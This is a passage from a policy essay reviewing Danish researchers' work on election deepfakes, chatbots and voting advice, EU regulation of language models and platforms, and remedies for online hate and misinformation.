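Evidence from actual campaigns is less dramatic. Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, examined known cases of AI use in that year's elections around the world. Half involved no intent to deceive, and the deceptive ones would mostly have been cheap to produce without AI. In one of the best-known deceptions, which Petersen and Bechmann also mention, phone calls in early 2024 used an imitation of Joe Biden's voice to tell New Hampshire voters to stay at home. However,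 known cases are a poor guide to the total because a successful fake may never be exposed.

Petersen and Bechmann report false stories on social platforms during the Danish municipal election of November 2025 and the general election of March 2026, claiming that Islam forbids voting. They do not attribute the stories to AI, and anyone could have written them without it.

More serious allegations have come from Malaysia, whose government asked the American company Anthropic for information about the alleged use of its technology in an influence operation aimed at Malaysian voters, according to Tjekdet's *AI-chatbot blev misbrugt til at sprede politisk propaganda* (2026). Such an operation shows that someone was willing to try to influence voters, but it provides little evidence about whether any of them changed sides.

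Tjekdet's *Kunstig intelligens skaber nye problemer ved det amerikanske valg* (2026) reported that the US midterms of November 2026 were the first federal election in which millions of voters consulted chatbots. A chatbot that gives the wrong registration deadline can keep someone from voting without changing their opinions, so experiments on persuasion would not detect this harm.

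## The remedies he supports

Petersen has co-written two sets of proposals. In the *Politiken* columns of 2023, he and his co-authors called for specific measures against the dangers of language models. The last chapter of the 2026 book mostly lists what citizens, politicians, companies and authorities could do, because the book is part of the power study, which leaves the choice of policy to politicians. But Petersen and Bechmann do argue that authorities must make companies obey existing EU law, that platforms need more regulation, and that politicians have a duty to behave better online.

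### Rules for language models

In May 2023, while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, Adler-Nissen and colleagues called for enforcement of existing law and for more regulation and consumer protection. The draft act divided AI systems into four risk groups and required high-risk systems to be evaluated before they were sold or used. Negotiators had just added requirements for models like ChatGPT. The four professors doubted that the act would come in time or go far enough.

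A month later, Søgaard and colleagues made more specific proposals. They wanted companies to declare whether a product works better for some groups than for others, much as food packaging lists nutrients. They suggested considering a ban on features designed to hold attention, such as endless feeds. They also proposed a committee of people with much to gain or lose from the technology, including dyslexics, engineers, health care assistants and schoolteachers, to examine whether the AI Act and Danish law would leave anyone behind.

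One objection to regulation is that it slows innovation. *Digital Revival*, a report edited by Stagnaro and Năsulea (2025) for the think-tank network Epicenter, blames regulation for Europe's lack of leading technology companies. Adler-Nissen and colleagues had already argued that regulation can also promote innovation, as in green energy. The comparison is only partly convincing, because governments helped wind power by creating demand for it, whereas the AI Act sets conditions for a product that people already want.

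In the June column, Søgaard and colleagues give the example of a municipal clerk who wants help from a language model. They say she can hardly use the best ones legally, because their makers do not guarantee adequate security for personal data. A company that did guarantee it would have thousands of customers waiting, including teachers, doctors and home carers, so in that case a strict rule rewards the first company to comply.

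### Agreeing on a model's values

China had recently decided to regulate language models when the first column appeared, requiring among other things that they generate no anti-socialist or subversive content. Chinese developers feared falling behind, but Adler-Nissen and colleagues thought the rules might help them. The developers would probably have the Chinese market to themselves and would quickly have to become good at value alignment, or making an AI system act in line with a society's values and norms.

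The professors thought both countries faced the same technical task of stopping a model from producing text that society cannot stand behind. The political task is harder in a democracy, because its citizens must first agree on what they can and cannot stand behind. For Denmark, the professors suggested that models should reflect basic democratic values and should not facilitate bias, cheating, deception or an excessive drain on attention, or sow discord between groups.

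People would disagree even about this short list. Hardly anyone favours deception, but some voters see legitimate criticism where others see an attempt to sow discord. The technical tasks also differ more than the column suggests. A model can avoid subversive content by refusing to discuss a subject, but it has to get the facts right to avoid deceiving people, and it has to describe each of ten or more Danish parties accurately to be fair to them.

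The Danish study of chatbots' voting advice shows how far away such an agreement is. According to the University of Copenhagen, users cannot see why a chatbot recommends a party or what data the answer is based on. Most chatbots were trained mainly on English-language sources, typically American ones, so nobody knows how good their information about Danish politics is. Danes would therefore have to agree on what counts as fair advice and then find a way to check that a foreign company's model gives it.

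### A public language model

Søgaard and colleagues called regulation necessary but "not enough". They wanted a publicly funded alternative to the commercial models, a "Cern of language modelling", named after the physics laboratory that European states run jointly. Open-source models were improving fast and cost little to adapt, but the five professors doubted they could catch up with OpenAI and Google on their own. The two companies had far more computers and could reach users through Microsoft's software and Google's search engine, and OpenAI could improve its product by learning from its many users.

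They argued that the public sector has its own channels for reaching citizens and its own systems for age verification and data security. They expected to attract skilled staff because many were already leaving the companies. They thought daily operation would cost more than training the model, and compared the operating cost to that of roads or hospitals. But they gave no budget for a rival to companies with almost unlimited computing power, and their plan for raising the money was to "pass the hat around" among foundations, private donors and politicians.

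A government that pays for a chatbot may also be tempted to influence its answers about the government. Petersen and Bechmann made a similar point about social platforms in 2026, warning against giving governments, including future ones inside the EU, too much power over content. Public broadcasters offer a possible answer, since the state can fund them and still leave editorial decisions to others. The column does not discuss how a public language model would get the same independence.

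### The government's expert group

Two of Petersen's co-authors, Adler-Nissen and Lehmann, also advised the Danish government on these questions, and their advice could easily be mistaken for his. The government set up an expert group on the technology giants in June 2022. *Danish government plans to rein in tech giants* (2023), from SODAS, the University of Copenhagen's centre for social data science, lists both as members. The group first made 13 recommendations on the companies' business models, which the government decided to follow.

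A further 13 recommendations, on AI, came on 29 February 2024, according to the Danish Ministry of Industry, Business and Financial Affairs' *Ekspertgruppens AI-anbefalinger* (2024). They concern how the technology giants develop and use AI, and are meant to give AI a place in society that lets people benefit from it. The report behind them is Flyverbom, Thinggaard and colleagues (2024), *Boundaries for big tech's development and use of artificial intelligence*. Its eleven authors include Adler-Nissen and Lehmann but not Petersen, so the recommendations are not his. There is no documented case of him serving on another expert group on generative AI.

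The group's last report, in December 2024, covered ways to avoid relying too heavily on the technology giants for digital infrastructure. In Copenhagen Business School's *Third report from government expert group, headed by MSC Professor Mikkel Flyverbom* (2025), Flyverbom objects that these companies focus on technology and commercial gain and do not necessarily prioritize democratic values or protecting citizens. Petersen and Bechmann share that concern.

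### Why companies are unlikely to act unprompted

Magtudredningen 2.0 writes in its brief on the 2026 book that it is hardly realistic to expect the platforms to take enough responsibility by themselves. The most concrete evidence comes from SafeNet, an EU-supported project that has monitored hate speech in 19 EU countries since January 2023 (Kristensen 2024, *Social media platforms fail to remove illegal hate speech*). Researchers looked for posts they judged illegal, reported them and recorded what the platforms did.

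*Fact sheet No. 10*, from INACH, an international network against online hate, gives the Danish results. Facebook removed 80 of 545 reported posts and comments (15 per cent), and X removed 204 of 731 (28 per cent). Facebook assessed fewer than a quarter of the reports within 24 hours and gave no feedback on 142. Across the platforms, 28 per cent of reports went unanswered, somewhat fewer than the "around a third" in the book.

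Experts, not courts, judged these posts illegal, and Facebook may have disagreed with them about some of the 465 posts it left up. That would not excuse leaving so many reports unanswered. Results from elsewhere also suggest that companies can do better. Under an earlier voluntary EU code, platforms removed 72 per cent of the illegal hate speech reported to them, according to ITPro's *European Commission says tech giants are more effectively examining illegal hate speech*. In Spain, they removed 65 per cent of the content that a public observatory reported in May 2026, but only 12 per cent of what was reported through ordinary users' channels, according to Digital Watch's *Spain reports higher removal of online hate speech content* (2026). The posts and national laws differ, so the rates are not strictly comparable, but the gap within Spain suggests that removal depends heavily on who reports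 the content.

Petersen and Bechmann find little commercial pressure for change. Few users left when Meta loosened its moderation, though more Danes have abandoned X than any other platform. They also write that advertisers do not seem to have left X in early 2025, but the article they cite appears from its headline to be about Danish advertisers and Meta. They see more hope in competition for young people, who are much more likely than older users to report hateful content. A platform might also gain from labelling deepfakes if doubt about what is real is driving people away from its news. But they expect that only European pressure will make companies put profit second, and they compare the political action needed to earlier action on the tobacco and pharmaceutical industries.

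### Enforcing EU law

Petersen and Bechmann argue that the central task for authorities is to make companies comply with existing rules, and they name three EU laws. The GDPR protects personal data, largely by requiring consent. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to deal with illegal content, keep archives of political advertisements and allow analysis of the risks they create. The AI Act, among other things, requires labels on some AI-generated content.

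Removing every illegal post would leave most of the problem in place, because most of the hostile and false posts in the book are legal and the Digital Services Act does not make falsehood illegal. The act's other duties matter more here, because the largest platforms must also assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate, which can include risks from legal content. In March 2024 the European Commission issued guidance on how they should limit such risks, including the spread of deepfakes during elections, according to the Danish Ministry of Digital Affairs' *AI-kloner og falske valgplakater*.

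The Digital Services Act has applied in full since February 2024, but the Commission imposed its first fine under it only in December 2025. It fined X 120 million euros for misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and obstructing researchers' access to data. Two months earlier, it had preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram made it too hard for users to report illegal content. Petersen and Bechmann blame such delays on the platforms' wealth and lobbying, and they note that the EU and the United States are now in conflict over regulation.

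The AI Act also came later than the columnists had hoped. It entered into force in August 2024. Denmark was among the first EU countries to pass a law putting parts of it into effect, in May 2025, according to a course page from Aalborg University. The act's rules for general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT began to apply in August 2025, and the duty to disclose deepfakes followed a year later. The rules for many high-risk systems were also due in August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed that May to postpone them to December 2027.

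Stricter enforcement could also make platforms remove too much. A company that risks a fine for leaving an illegal post up, but nothing for deleting a legal one, will delete when in doubt. The Danish Institute for Human Rights insists in *The protection of free speech when social media removes content* that removal must not undermine free speech or the rule of law. Petersen and Bechmann accept that open debate, including angry debate, is a common good. They therefore suggest that platforms make borderline posts less visible instead of deleting them. Such demotion is milder than deletion but can be harder to notice and contest. The Digital Services Act partly addresses this by requiring platforms to give users reasons for demoting their posts.

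### Restraint by politicians

The book makes its firmest moral demand of politicians, whose role and duty, the authors write, is to support a healthy public debate. Politicians face what economists call a collective action problem. Whatever the others do, each gains by attacking, because one politician's restraint changes little when the rest post hostile content, and a hostile post gets even more attention when the rest hold back. One member of parliament said in an interview quoted in Magtudredningen 2.0 that a post could get 1,500 likes by feeding people's worst instincts.

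Petersen and Bechmann therefore suggest a mutual agreement to refrain from hostile and unreliable content. They think it might work in Denmark, where parties are used to cooperating and politicians suffer from the hatred themselves. The Ministry of Digital Affairs reports that European parties made a similar pledge on generative AI in April 2024, promising not to spread deepfakes and similar material in that year's European Parliament election. But a pledge binds only those who sign it, and a new party that wants attention has the most to gain by staying out. Petersen and Bechmann also leave enforcement to voters, even though voters click on the hostile posts.

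They also ask whether politicians should moderate the comments under their posts, where superspreaders find much of their audience. Moderation takes staff and time. It also goes against a politician's short-term interest, because every comment, friendly or not, helps make the original post more visible.

### Credible sources and fewer conflicts

Other options aim to make society more resistant, whatever the platforms do. Magtudredningen 2.0 stresses large public service media as a source of credible information that most people use. If the main danger is information scepticism, the majority needs a source it can still rely on, and it matters less if these media do not reach people who already distrust them. Support for fact-checkers and edited news media is another option in the book.

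It also proposes clear labels for AI-generated content and registers where people could check whether something is authentic. Petersen and Bechmann expect these to end the general use of unlabelled AI content. That is too optimistic, because fraudsters and propagandists have no reason to label their work, and once people are used to labels, an unlabelled fake may look more genuine. Marking authentic material from credible sources, which they also mention, avoids part of this problem because the honest publisher does the labelling. Training can also help people spot misinformation, but it often has to be repeated for the effect to last.

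The slowest option is to ease the conflicts that make superspreaders angry. It follows from Petersen's view that online hatred has offline causes, but it is the hardest to turn into policy. Parties disagree about how to reduce inequality or frustration, and a reform that satisfies one group may anger another. Improving living conditions might also miss many hostile users, who in Denmark tend to come from richer and better-educated homes. Petersen and his co-authors also suggest more leisure and cultural activities to draw people away from the platforms, but they cite no evidence that this would reduce hatred or misinformation.

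### European platforms and user control

In the long run, the EU could support European platforms that are easier to hold to democratic rules. Magtudredningen 2.0 suggests requiring their algorithms to favour informative and credible content. One experiment in the book indicates that this need not drive users away, since people who got more news on YouTube watched more of it. The book also suggests preventing American technology giants from buying successful European firms.

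The main obstacle is getting people to move. Nobody wants to leave a platform while friends, colleagues and news sources remain on it, even if all of them would prefer to go. Many American researchers did move together from X to Bluesky, but earlier protest platforms such as Ello and Diaspora lost users once the protest faded. Petersen and Bechmann think politicians, public institutions and media would have to go first. They also worry that if only some people move, users might split across platforms by political taste and lose a common debate. They regard European platforms as tempting but risky, and probably useful only in the long term.

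For the medium term they prefer more transparency and more user control over recommendation algorithms. Users could adjust a setting for how much hateful, misleading or AI-generated content they see. People could then speak freely within the law without everyone else having to listen. Surveys give this some support, since Twitter users said they wanted less negative content than the algorithm showed them. But according to the book, people often fail to act on such preferences, just as they fail to eat as healthily as they would like. People who stop to watch a quarrel may never change the setting, so the default would matter a great deal, and the platform would still choose it unless the law did.
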